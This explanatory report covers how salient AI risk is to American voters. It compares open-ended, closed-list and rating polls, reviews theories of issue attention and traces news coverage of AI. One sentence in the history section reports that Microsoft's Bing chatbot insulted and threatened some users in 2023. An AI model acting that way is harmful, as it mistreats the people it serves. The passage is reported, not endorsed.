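# Public attention to AI risk and its effect on politics

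## What is salience, and how does it differ from opinion?

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they think about politics or decide how to vote. Artificial intelligence (AI) has low salience in the United States, although worry about it is widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When the polling company Gallup asked adults that month to name the country's most important problem, only 1% gave answers classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, while 30% named the government or poor leadership.

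The gap appears even within a single group of people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll in which 3,008 registered voters answered both kinds of question in late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which is roughly nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Only about 2% of the sample both thought extinction likely and listed AI, so most of the voters who listed AI seem to have had something other than extinction in mind.

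### Concern, direction and awareness

A person can be very worried about ten things at once, but salience is relative. People have limited time and attention, so when they start to care more about one issue, they may care less about others (Good Authority, 2024). For example, a hot summer with wildfires can push crime down the list of issues people care about most, even if crime has not changed. The 73% and 1% figures can therefore both be accurate for the same public.

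The direction of opinion, meaning whether people think a thing is good or bad or which policy they favour, is another separate matter. On AI it is fairly clear. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected respondents. The wording shifted the numbers a good deal (37% took the middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one), but negative views outnumbered positive ones every time. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. A senator can learn from that margin which side voters are on, but not whether any of them would change their vote over it.

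Awareness, or whether people have heard of something, is also a poor guide to salience. In *Food & Medicine*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, de la Fuente (2025) reported a November 2025 survey of 2,000 registered voters. Some 69% had heard a lot or some about the Epstein files, and 77% about the demolition of the White House's East Wing. Respondents then picked the most and least compelling political messages in each of several sets, a method known as MaxDiff. Cuts to food assistance ranked first of the 14 messages, while the Epstein files and the East Wing did poorly. The messages were arguments against President Trump and congressional Republicans, so strictly the exercise measured which attack worked best. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters care most about whatever they have heard most about.

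### Three ways of asking

Pollsters measure salience mainly with three kinds of question. In an open-ended priority question, people name the most important problem without being given a list. In a closed-list priority question, they pick their top issue or issues from a list. In an importance rating, they rate each issue separately, from "very important" to "not important at all", so they don't have to choose between issues.

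The results differ widely. In September 2026, 3% of adults answering Gallup's open-ended question named elections, election reform or democracy. In November, about three in ten voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) picked the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that when Pew asked registered voters to rate issues one by one that autumn, clear majorities in both parties called the future of democracy very important to their vote. The economy drew 31% in the Gallup poll, about 40% in the AP poll and 84% in the Pew poll. Gallup's own results also vary with the type of question. Health care was among the leading issues when Gallup had voters rate them in October, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), and *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib,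 2026) put the share of registered voters calling it "extremely important" at 50%. A month earlier, 3% had named it in response to the open-ended question.

Question format can produce a tenfold difference between these polls, but the slight differences in population and the different weeks cannot. Without a list, people say what comes to mind first, and few mention more than one or two things (Gallup accepts several answers, and its September total came to 133%). A list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of, but they cannot choose an issue that the pollster leaves off. When respondents rate issues, they can call all of them very important, and many do. Quinnipiac University Poll researchers asked how important it was that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems, and 74% chose "very important". A campaigner who quotes that figure and an AI lobbyist who quotes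 Gallup's 1% would both be quoting real results.

Ratings may also fail to show which issues affect a person's vote. If they captured salience, a voter's opinions on the issues she rates as important should do more to explain her vote than her opinions on the rest. Niemi and Bartels (1985) tested this in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, using importance questions that the National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of American voters, introduced in 1979 and 1980. Across several question formats, samples and coding schemes, the ratings added little or nothing to the explanation of people's votes. Two responses to the problem are forced choices, such as MaxDiff, and quadratic voting, in which respondents get a fixed number of credits and each extra vote on the same issue uses more credits than the last. Good Authority describes these newer methods as promising but slow to administer.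 Their results also still depend on which options the researcher lists.

Open-ended questions are the hardest test of AI's salience, and closed lists are an easier one. AI can score low on an open-ended question even when the question doesn't ask about a "problem". When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July what they wanted candidates to talk about, 29% gave an economic answer, and AI was not among the answers given by at least 4%.

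### The trouble with "most important problem"

Open-ended questions have the longest history, and most research on salience over time relies on them. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argues that they mix up two things, how important an issue is and how bad the situation is. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, starts from a standard model of voting, in which a voter judges a politician by adding up the distance between them on each issue. In its simplest form:

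judgment = a + B × Σ b<sub>j</sub> |S<sub>j</sub> − Q<sub>j</sub>|

Here S<sub>j</sub> is what the voter wants on issue j, Q<sub>j</sub> is where the politician stands, and B is negative because distance counts against the politician. The weights b<sub>j</sub> add up to one, and "importance" ought to mean these weights. If Q<sub>j</sub> instead stands for actual policy or conditions, the distance |S<sub>j</sub> − Q<sub>j</sub>| is the size of the problem, the gap between what the voter wants and what she is getting. An "important problem" is the product of weight and gap, and the "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product. An issue with an importance of 0.9 and a problem of 0.1 scores 0.09. An issue with 0.5 on both scores 0.25, so it ranks higher even though the voter cares about it less.

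An issue can therefore drop out of the answers because things are going well, as the environment might if people think it is clean. The share of people who name an issue can also change because of unrelated events. Wlezien tested this on Gallup's answers from 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators as a proxy for the state of the economy and Americans' net dislike of Russia as a proxy for the threat from abroad. The two measures together accounted for about 73% of the variation in economic answers and just under 60% of the variation in foreign-policy answers. They also accounted for about 68% of the variation in all other answers, which by definition concerned neither the economy nor foreign policy. When the economy got worse, people named these other problems less.

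These percentages are rough. They rest on 28 yearly observations, and dislike of Russia is an imprecise measure. People who came to dislike Russia more may also have come to care more about defence, in which case the "problem" share includes some real change in importance. Wlezien's assumption that importance could account for no more than the unexplained remainder may therefore be too strict. The basic point still holds, and changing the wording of the question doesn't avoid it. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" produced strikingly similar answers. Using British data from the 2005 election, Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, also showed that respondents often cited issues prominent in the campaign without being particularly knowledgeable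 about them, so they may have been naming what topped the national agenda rather than their own priorities.

All this makes a 1% reading for AI hard to interpret in a year of high prices and a war with Iran. Voters may give AI little weight, or they may give it a fair amount but think that nothing very bad has happened yet. If inflation fell sharply, AI's percentage could rise without anyone changing their mind about AI.

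### Voters, news coverage and politicians

So far salience has meant public salience, the weight voters give an issue. Media salience is the amount of news coverage an issue gets, and political salience is how much candidates and legislators talk about it. The three influence each other. Good Authority calls the link between coverage and public concern a chicken-and-egg question, since editors bring topics to public attention but also cover what their audience already cares about.

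The attention of editors, voters and politicians can still diverge, because each group has different reasons for paying attention. A dramatic story can fill the news for a week while voters keep thinking about their electricity bills, as happened with the East Wing. Politicians prefer subjects on which voters already trust their party more, and neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Strategists on both sides may therefore have little reason to build a campaign around AI. Legislators can also be busy with a subject that hardly any voters follow, because companies with a stake in it have lobbied them.

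Politicians' beliefs about voters are another quantity to measure, and they matter because an official who fears voters can only act on a guess about them. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff, recorded such guesses in April. When asked for the three issues that would matter most to voters in the November midterms, 93% of the staffers included inflation and the cost of living, and 6% included AI or data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs.

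### Donor-driven and voter-driven politics

In donor-driven politics, few voters are watching an issue, so officials can follow funders and lobbyists on it at little risk. In voter-driven politics, officials base their positions on what they expect voters to reward or punish. These are two ends of a scale, and an issue can move along it.

Suppose a town council is awarding the contract for towing illegally parked cars. Hardly anyone follows the decision except the towing firms. One of them helped pay for several councillors' campaign leaflets, and it gets the contract on generous terms. Then it starts charging $400 to release a car. The local paper runs a few stories, and residents fill the next council meeting. The councillors still have the same donors, but now they vote to cap the fee. Residents never liked high towing fees, so their opinion has not changed, but the issue has become more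 salient to them.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls bargaining near the donor end "quiet politics", where organised business has the advantage. Even at the voter end, the majority does not always get its way. Good Authority gives the example of gun control, which most Americans support in polls but a smaller group of highly motivated voters has repeatedly blocked. Such groups, called issue publics, turn out and vote on their one issue, so an official may reasonably fear them more than a majority with a mild preference.

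Much of the money in American AI politics moves through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They mostly buy ads for or against candidates, and the ads need not mention the issue the donors care about.

### What "AI risk" covers

Pollsters use "AI" for a bundle of worries that have little in common beyond the technology:

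- Extinction or loss of human control. This is the subject of Quinnipiac's 73%, and Labow found that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.
- Misuse by people, for instance in fraud or weapons. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of adults worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity, against 33% who worry more about AI agents acting on their own.
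- Jobs. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it may take jobs.
- Children, including the effects of chatbots on minors and of AI on schoolwork.
- Electricity prices and data centers, along with water use and other environmental harm.

Each of these can be salient without the others. A voter who is furious about a data center at the edge of town may never have thought about extinction. Another who is angry about her electricity bill may not connect it with AI. One of the four strongest messages in de la Fuente's survey, for example, blamed congressional Republicans for higher electricity bills. The partisan gap also varies by issue. Labow found Democrats and Republicans about equally keen on human control and on protecting workers, but further apart on environmental harm. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect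 big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks in general very serious.

Because AI bundles several issues together, its salience is also hard to measure. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may well tell Gallup "unemployment", which probably counts as an economic answer. A closed list can instead combine separate concerns. Punchbowl News offered congressional staff "artificial intelligence/data centers" as a single option, so a rise in that 6% could reflect fear of losing control of AI or a fight over a substation.

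## How much do voters care about AI, and is that changing?

When pollsters make Americans choose between issues, no more than about 6% choose AI, and in most polls the figure is 4% or lower. The share has barely changed in polls that repeat the same question, although there is some evidence that AI gained importance during 2025 from a very low base. Worry about AI is far more widespread and may be growing slowly.

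### Answers without a list

The longest-running measure is Gallup's monthly poll, which asks a random sample of adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Fewer than 0.5% of the 1,200 adults polled between July 1 and 19, 2026 gave an answer about "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). The category reached 1% in December 2025 and April 2026 (Gallup, May 2026 release), and again in August and September. It stayed below 0.5% in the other seven months from November 2025 to September 2026.

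Half a percent of 1,200 respondents is six people, so the moves between "less than 0.5%" and 1% could come from a handful of answers and are not evidence of a trend. Real changes in priorities are much larger in this series. Immigration fell from 20% in February to 8% in May, and war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 8% in April.

Gallup's 2026 polls don't support the idea that a bad economy is crowding AI out of "most important problem" answers, a possibility suggested by Wlezien's work on that question. Economic answers rose from 25% in February to 38% in August. If they had been crowding out AI, technology answers should have been more common in February than in August, but they were slightly less common. This is a weak test because so few people named technology.

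In September, crime, education, national security, abortion and the environment each drew the same 1% share as technology. A share that small means hardly anyone thinks of the issue first, but it doesn't show that the issue is politically harmless, since politicians fight hard over several of these.

On December 4–8, 2025, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,146 adults "which problems would you like the government to be working on" in 2026, and let them list up to five (AP-NORC, 2025). Only 27 people, or 3% of those who gave a valid answer, mentioned something in the category "Technology/social media/AI". Some of them presumably had social media in mind, so the share for AI alone was probably lower. Immigration was mentioned by 44% and health care by 41%, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a brief on the same poll.

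Gallup's respondents give about 1.3 answers each, while AP-NORC's could give up to five, so AP-NORC's 3% doesn't clearly show more concern about AI than Gallup's 1%. Software grouped the AP-NORC responses by topic and a person checked the results. As with Gallup, some worries about AI may have been counted under other topics, such as unemployment and jobs, which 14% of AP-NORC's respondents mentioned.

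Americans asked to name the most important problem may be unusually unlikely to pick a new issue, because those who are angry at the government already have an obvious first answer, whatever they think about AI. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a separate survey, in which Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Politics was the top answer in the United States and only eight other countries.

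### Choosing from a list

Echelon Insights, a polling firm founded by two Republican pollsters, regularly asks likely voters to pick "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list, and then the second biggest. The *January 2026 Omnibus Topline* (Echelon Insights, 2026), a survey of 1,029 voters, listed 15 issues, and AI was not among them. The February list (Echelon Insights, 2026) also had 15. By May the firm had added AI, bringing the list to 16.

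Few voters chose AI as a top issue. In Echelon Insights' *May 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026), which covered 1,008 voters on May 14–18, 2% chose AI first and another 2% chose it second. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports identical AI figures for the July wave (1,004 voters, July 9–13). AI's combined 4% put it level with taxes and ahead of race relations, education, gun rights, abortion and drug abuse, but behind the environment (6%), crime (8%) and the cost of living (45%).

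Few voters seem to have wanted to name AI in January, when the list left it out. Respondents could choose "something else" and type in an answer, and about 6% did so as their first or second choice. The share was also 6% in May, when the list included AI. If many people had been typing in AI in January, the share should have dropped.

The poll Jain reported for The Argument, an online magazine, gave a slightly higher figure of 6%. It may differ from Echelon's 4% because the two polls used different lists or defined voters differently. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who see no effect on their own lives. They noted that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That fits their argument, although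 people might want to protect factory jobs for older reasons that have little to do with AI.

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters more directly what drove their votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm, said at a *Newsweek* webinar on November 10 that AI was "literally the bottom option", with 1% of respondents saying it drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Mills gives no sample size or question wording, so the exact number deserves less weight than Echelon's. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. On election day, the side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Many voters evidently had a clear preference about AI companies, but it did not decide their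 vote for Congress.

The largest election-day surveys provide little more than an upper limit on the share of voters who consider AI their top issue. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that those two issues made up about seven in ten answers in the AP Voter Poll, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

### Ratings, and the spread between polls

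Polls that ask people to rate importance produce much higher numbers, such as the Quinnipiac University Poll's 74% for AI guardrails. Those respondents didn't have to choose between issues. They were also rating a policy, and someone can think guardrails are very important without thinking about AI when voting.

Ratings can also distort comparisons between the parties, because a party with more motivated voters may rate nearly every issue higher. Saad found in October that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues. In the same season, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 3,917 registered voters, found that people backing Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than Republican supporters to be "extremely motivated" to vote. In a closed-list question, each voter has the same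 number of choices, so general enthusiasm can't raise every issue at once.

| Type of question | Poll | Who answered | What they could choose | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Gallup, July 2026 | 1,200 adults | Most important problem, several answers accepted | Under 0.5% (all computers and technology) |
| Open-ended | Gallup, September 2026 | Adults | Same question | 1% (all computers and technology) |
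| Open-ended | AP-NORC, December 2025 | 1,146 adults | Up to five problems | 3% (including social media) |
| Closed list | Echelon Insights, May 2026 | 1,008 likely voters | First and second choice from 16 | 2% first, 4% either |
| Closed list | Puck, July 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Same question | 2% first, 4% either |
| Closed list | Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Top two issues | 6% |
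| Closed list | Cygnal, in Mills, November 2026 | Voters after the midterms | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Importance rating | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Adults | Rating of AI guardrails | 74% "very important" |

Much of the difference between 1% and 6% seems to come from how many answers people can give. In Echelon's surveys, AI's share doubles from 2% to 4% among the same respondents when their second choice is counted. The jump to 74% happens when people don't have to choose between issues. These results suggest that around 2% of American voters consider AI the country's biggest issue and around 5% would put it in their top two.

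Pollsters' party ties explain little of the spread in their figures. Cygnal works for Republicans and Echelon has Republican founders, but their low figures are matched by those from Gallup and AP-NORC, which work for neither party. Party ties matter more when judging whether AI is becoming more important to voters, because the boldest claim about that comes from a Democratic firm.

### Who ranks AI high?

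In Echelon's May survey, 4% of voters put AI in their top two issues. The share was 6% among voters aged 18–34 and 2% among those aged 65 and over, and 5% among men and 3% among women. It was 4% for both people with a college degree and those without one. Voters with household incomes under $30,000 had the highest share of any income group, at 8%, but the next group up was at 3%.

These percentages represent very few people. Echelon interviewed 139 voters under 35, so 6% is about eight respondents. The age difference is plausible. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, told the *Newsweek* webinar that younger union members in Michigan were worried about what AI would do to careers they were just starting. But one survey can't establish an age difference, and the income pattern looks like noise.

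Greater pessimism about AI doesn't seem to explain young people's higher figure. Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, surveyed 8,559 people online in January. According to its report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 47% of those aged 18–34 were optimistic about AI's future development and 36% were pessimistic. Among people aged 65 and over, 41% were optimistic and 44% pessimistic. If both surveys are right, the age group that cares most about AI as an issue is also the more optimistic one. Younger voters may care more because they expect AI to change more of their lives.

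Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, but they don't seem to rank it higher as an issue. In May, 5% of Republicans, 3% of Democrats and 3% of independents put AI in their top two issues, a difference too small to mean much. Democrats may have had more pressing concerns. The state of democracy was a top-two issue for 38% of them and 9% of Republicans, and political corruption for 33% and 21%. Neither party has given its supporters much guidance on AI either. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

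### Is worry about AI growing?

Voters' concern about AI is probably growing, but the best like-for-like comparison shows only a small change. Echelon asked in both January and July whether AI would on balance be more helpful or more harmful for humanity. The share answering "harmful" rose from 36% to 39%, while "helpful" slipped from 39% to 38%. Each survey had a margin of error of about three and a half points, so the shift could be due to chance. The share calling AI models unreliable also rose, from 39% to 43%. YouGov reported in 2026 that concerns were rising quickly.

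Other polls confirm that worry about AI is widespread but don't show whether it is rising or falling. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 63% of voters in July were more concerned than excited about AI and 14% were more excited. Pew's figures for all adults were 52% and 9%. This difference doesn't show that worry rose, because the polls covered different populations and many more of Pew's respondents chose a middle answer.

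Polls on extinction are easy to misread in the same way. In early June, The Argument found that 27% of people thought extinction likely, and in September the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned about it. Because the two polls measured different things, they do not show that public fear nearly tripled over the summer. A person can be quite concerned about something she thinks will probably never happen, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. To measure a trend in fear of extinction, a pollster has to ask about it in the same words each time.

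Mentioning AI in a poll question can also raise the concern people report. On March 11, Blue Rose asked 6,594 people how concerned they were about themselves or a family member losing a job in the next year, and 52% were concerned. When the question specified losing the job because of AI, 56% were. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The four-point difference is small, but it suggests that some people were reacting to the words "artificial intelligence" as well as estimating a risk.

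The same set of questions may help explain why many people worry about AI but few treat it as a priority. Some 79% were concerned about young people finding fewer job opportunities because of AI, and 79% about the government having no plan to protect workers, compared with 56% who were concerned about their own household. Many people see AI as something that will mainly affect others, or affect them later, while grocery prices affect them now.

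### Has AI moved up the list?

The strongest claim that AI is becoming more important to voters comes from Blue Rose. In a presentation from about March 2026, it ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but reported that AI's importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

The two findings are compatible because one is about how much voters care and the other is about how much that has changed. Suppose a pollster scores issues from 0 to 100, and over a year the cost of living rises from 88 to 90 while AI rises from 10 to 25. AI has gained the most but still ranks near the bottom. Issues at the top also have little room to rise, so newer issues will tend to come first in a ranking by gains.

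It is hard to say how much AI really rose, because the slide with the ranking, unlike most of the others, gives no scores, question wording, sample size or dates. Blue Rose also has some interest in finding a rise. Later in the presentation it tests populist messages about AI as a way to raise support for Democrats, and that work is more valuable to clients if AI is becoming a major issue.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* summarises Blue Rose's research as showing that AI is a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Echelon's July list also put AI ahead of gun rights and abortion, but behind the environment and climate change. The two firms come from opposite sides of politics, yet they rank AI roughly similarly, above some well-known issues and far below prices.

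Neither of the repeated surveys can confirm the rise. Echelon only began offering AI as an option in the spring, after the period Blue Rose described, and found no change between May and July. Gallup's rounding is too coarse to measure the change well. AI's share of answers could quadruple from 0.2% to 0.8%, and Gallup's table would show a move from "less than 0.5%" to 1%. Echelon's addition of AI to its list is perhaps a clearer sign of change, though it shows only that pollsters were paying more attention.

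Blue Rose also argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, with AI as a new tool of a rigged system. If so, all the priority polls understate concern about AI, because some people who answer "cost of living" are partly talking about AI. Mamo heard something similar on the campaign trail, where voters were less angry about any specific use of AI than about a world that felt "less and less in their control". This may well be true of some voters, but one could say the same of trade, energy or housing, and the idea needs to be tested.

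In its July survey, Puck asked the 294 respondents who had chosen political corruption as one of their top two issues to describe, in their own words, what kind of corruption they had in mind. The largest group, 39%, meant corruption within the Trump administration, and 9% meant the influence of wealthy elites and corporations. A pollster could ask a similar follow-up question of people who choose the cost of living or jobs, and count how many mention AI.

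Even if polls are right that few voters prioritize AI now, that could change. In AP-NORC's polls, 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights as a priority in 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and 16% did in December 2024. Jain thinks concern about AI could rise in a similar way, and recalls that polls taken before the ruling did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. By December 2025, though, the share naming abortion or women's rights had fallen back to 4%.

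## What makes attention to AI rise, and why does it fade?

News coverage of AI surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and was still high in mid-2026, but the share of Americans who name AI as a top national problem has barely changed. Product releases seem to have done the most to put AI in the news, while electricity bills seem to have done the most to make it a local voting issue. Warnings about extinction have convinced many people without changing their priorities much. Attention to other problems has tended to fade once solutions looked expensive or something more urgent came along, and the same could happen to AI.

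### The issue-attention cycle

In the early 1970s the economist Anthony Downs wanted to know how long Americans would stay interested in pollution. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. Pre-problem. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people pay little attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events alert the public, as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967 did, and people feel confident that a solution is near.
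3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take a lot of money, and sacrifices from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. Decline. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a thought that feels threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm.
5. Post-problem. Interest returns only in bursts, although the issue still gets more attention on average than it did before the cycle. Agencies and programmes that politicians set up at the peak usually survive.

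Downs illustrated the third stage with cars. Drivers dislike smog and traffic, but millions keep buying cars because cars get them where they want to go.

Downs didn't think every problem goes through the cycle. The problems that go through it tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting to watch, or no longer are. Downs gave examples but no measurements, and his stages have no fixed length, so almost any rise and fall in attention can fit them.

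Newsrooms have a similar cycle. *A topic among others*, a study based on interviews with Finnish journalists about the COVID-19 pandemic, describes how coverage of a big story grows at first, as outlets copy each other and assign more reporters. Later the journalists run out of angles and sources, and their editors become harder to persuade.

### News coverage, events and policy windows

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage affects which issues people think about, even when it doesn't change their opinions. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) tested this during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted the political news by issue in nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that residents relied on.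 The correlation between how much prominent coverage each issue got and how often voters named it was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. Voters didn't seem to follow only the news about the party they preferred. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities matched the news as a whole more closely.

That correlation is based on a few issues in one town, and McCombs and Shaw said that it did not prove an agenda-setting effect. Editors and voters may both have been reacting to the Vietnam War.

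The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain how attention turns into policy by describing three separate streams: problems competing for notice, proposals that specialists have ready, and politics, which includes the national mood and who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and advocates have a short time to get their proposal onto the government's agenda. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021), Kingdon thought that statistics about a problem were often not enough, and that it also needed a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. He called this push a focusing event.

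Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition so that researchers could test it. He defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or community, or point to possible harm there, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found large differences in what followed. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. Birkland found fewer concrete results after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Its effects were intangible, and nuclear power was already a polarized subject.

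Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at longer periods. In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, most policies barely change for years because a small group of specialists handles them and everyone else considers the subject technical. Then someone finds a new way to describe the subject, and outsiders get involved and take it to other committees, courts or levels of government. Policy can then change a lot in a short time. If the theory is right, steady results in Gallup's polls are a poor guide to how fast attention to AI could rise.

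### When issues compete

Attention to one issue may crowd out attention to another, because newspapers and their readers have room for only a few issues at a time. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, noted that the front page of *The New York Times* usually carried about eight stories, and that survey respondents who could name as many issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average.

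Zhu tested this with 48 weeks of news and polling from June 1990 to April 1991, when Americans' main concerns were the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. News about the deficit and news about the war each drew people away from worrying about the other, but both increased concern about the recession, which Zhu put down to reporters speculating about the damage to the economy. He had only 16 polls, though, and filled the gaps by assuming that opinion moved in a straight line between polls, so the weekly pattern is less certain than it looks. A later study by Zhu and Winson Peng covered about 60 years of American public opinion and also found competition to be the most common relationship between issues, according to *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), an announcement from Zhu's own research centre, CCR.

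The pandemic provided a more dramatic example. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed all the links that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. The proportion of shares that mentioned climate change or global warming fell by 80%, from 0.25% on a typical day before late March 2020 to 0.05% over the following months. The number of climate links dropped too, so the percentage did not fall only because people were sharing more pandemic news. Climate sharing recovered for a while that autumn, during record wildfires, most of all in the West, where many of the fires were.

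Other crises seem to reduce attention to a problem more reliably than they reduce worry about it. In Britain, climate change got less attention on Twitter during the pandemic, but *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* reports very little evidence that concern fell between two surveys 14 months apart. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about the climate falls during armed conflicts, but says the overall evidence is mixed on whether people have a fixed amount of worry.

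### Forty years of AI in the news

News coverage of AI has already gone through one long decline. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) tracks the share of news articles that discussed AI from 1986 to 2016. The share fell as the "AI winter" set in around 1987, when funding shrank and many projects disappointed their backers. It was lowest in 1995 and began to rise steeply in late 2009. The coverage reflected interest in AI in general, and much of it was probably hopeful.

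ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience at the end of 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users, which caused a media furore. In March an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November, and South Korea co-hosted a second in May 2024.

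Researchers agree that coverage of AI has grown a lot. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites five studies that found a sharp increase. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage had increased strongly and was largely positive about AI, often with an economic angle.

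Search data also show a change in what people wanted to know about AI. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines monthly Google searches in the United States for 20 AI-related terms into an index. One factor, which the paper treats as general interest in AI, accounts for 58.8% of the variation. A second factor, which accounts for 13.1%, separates a later surge in searches about generative AI and governance from earlier patterns. To check the index, the paper compares it with the share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, and reports a correlation of 0.57. This is very weak support because the comparison has only three data points. Three pairs of random numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

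In early 2025 the political conversation turned to growth and competition with China. On his first full day back in office, President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that month, and in February the Paris summit put investment ahead of safety. Attention to AI stayed high, but less of it was about danger. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) analyzed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the coverage and DeepSeek in 19%. OpenAI accounted for 22% of the coverage of individual companies and Anthropic for 4%, although Anthropic had presented itself as the company that took risk most seriously.

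The best count of recent coverage comes from *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026), which searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets. From January 2025 to June 2026, AI consistently appeared in about 10% of all stories. Climate change appeared in about 2%, and only about 0.05% mentioned both.

The renewed political interest in AI from late 2025 therefore didn't come with a rise in total coverage. Fights over data centers, electricity prices and state laws probably changed what some stories were about. These fights also reached people who don't read technology news, through council meetings and local elections.

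### Why did voters not follow the news?

Coverage alone does not set voters' priorities. AI had about five times as much coverage as climate change, but slightly fewer voters chose it than chose the environment in Echelon's May poll.

The comparison is rough, because Simon's outlets are not all American and a story can mention AI without being about it. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain. McCombs and Shaw studied political news, in which reporters describe most issues as problems for the government to solve. A story about a new chatbot or Nvidia's share price gives readers no particular reason to name AI as a problem when Gallup polls them. Climate change gets less coverage, but the two parties have argued about it for decades.

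### What has moved attention?

**Product releases** have the clearest link to news coverage. ChatGPT and DeepSeek each brought a surge of stories, and Carma's figures suggest that popular products get far more coverage than a company's concern about safety. But AI's share of the news stayed near 10% throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026, even as companies kept releasing better models, so new models may now do more to maintain coverage than to increase it.

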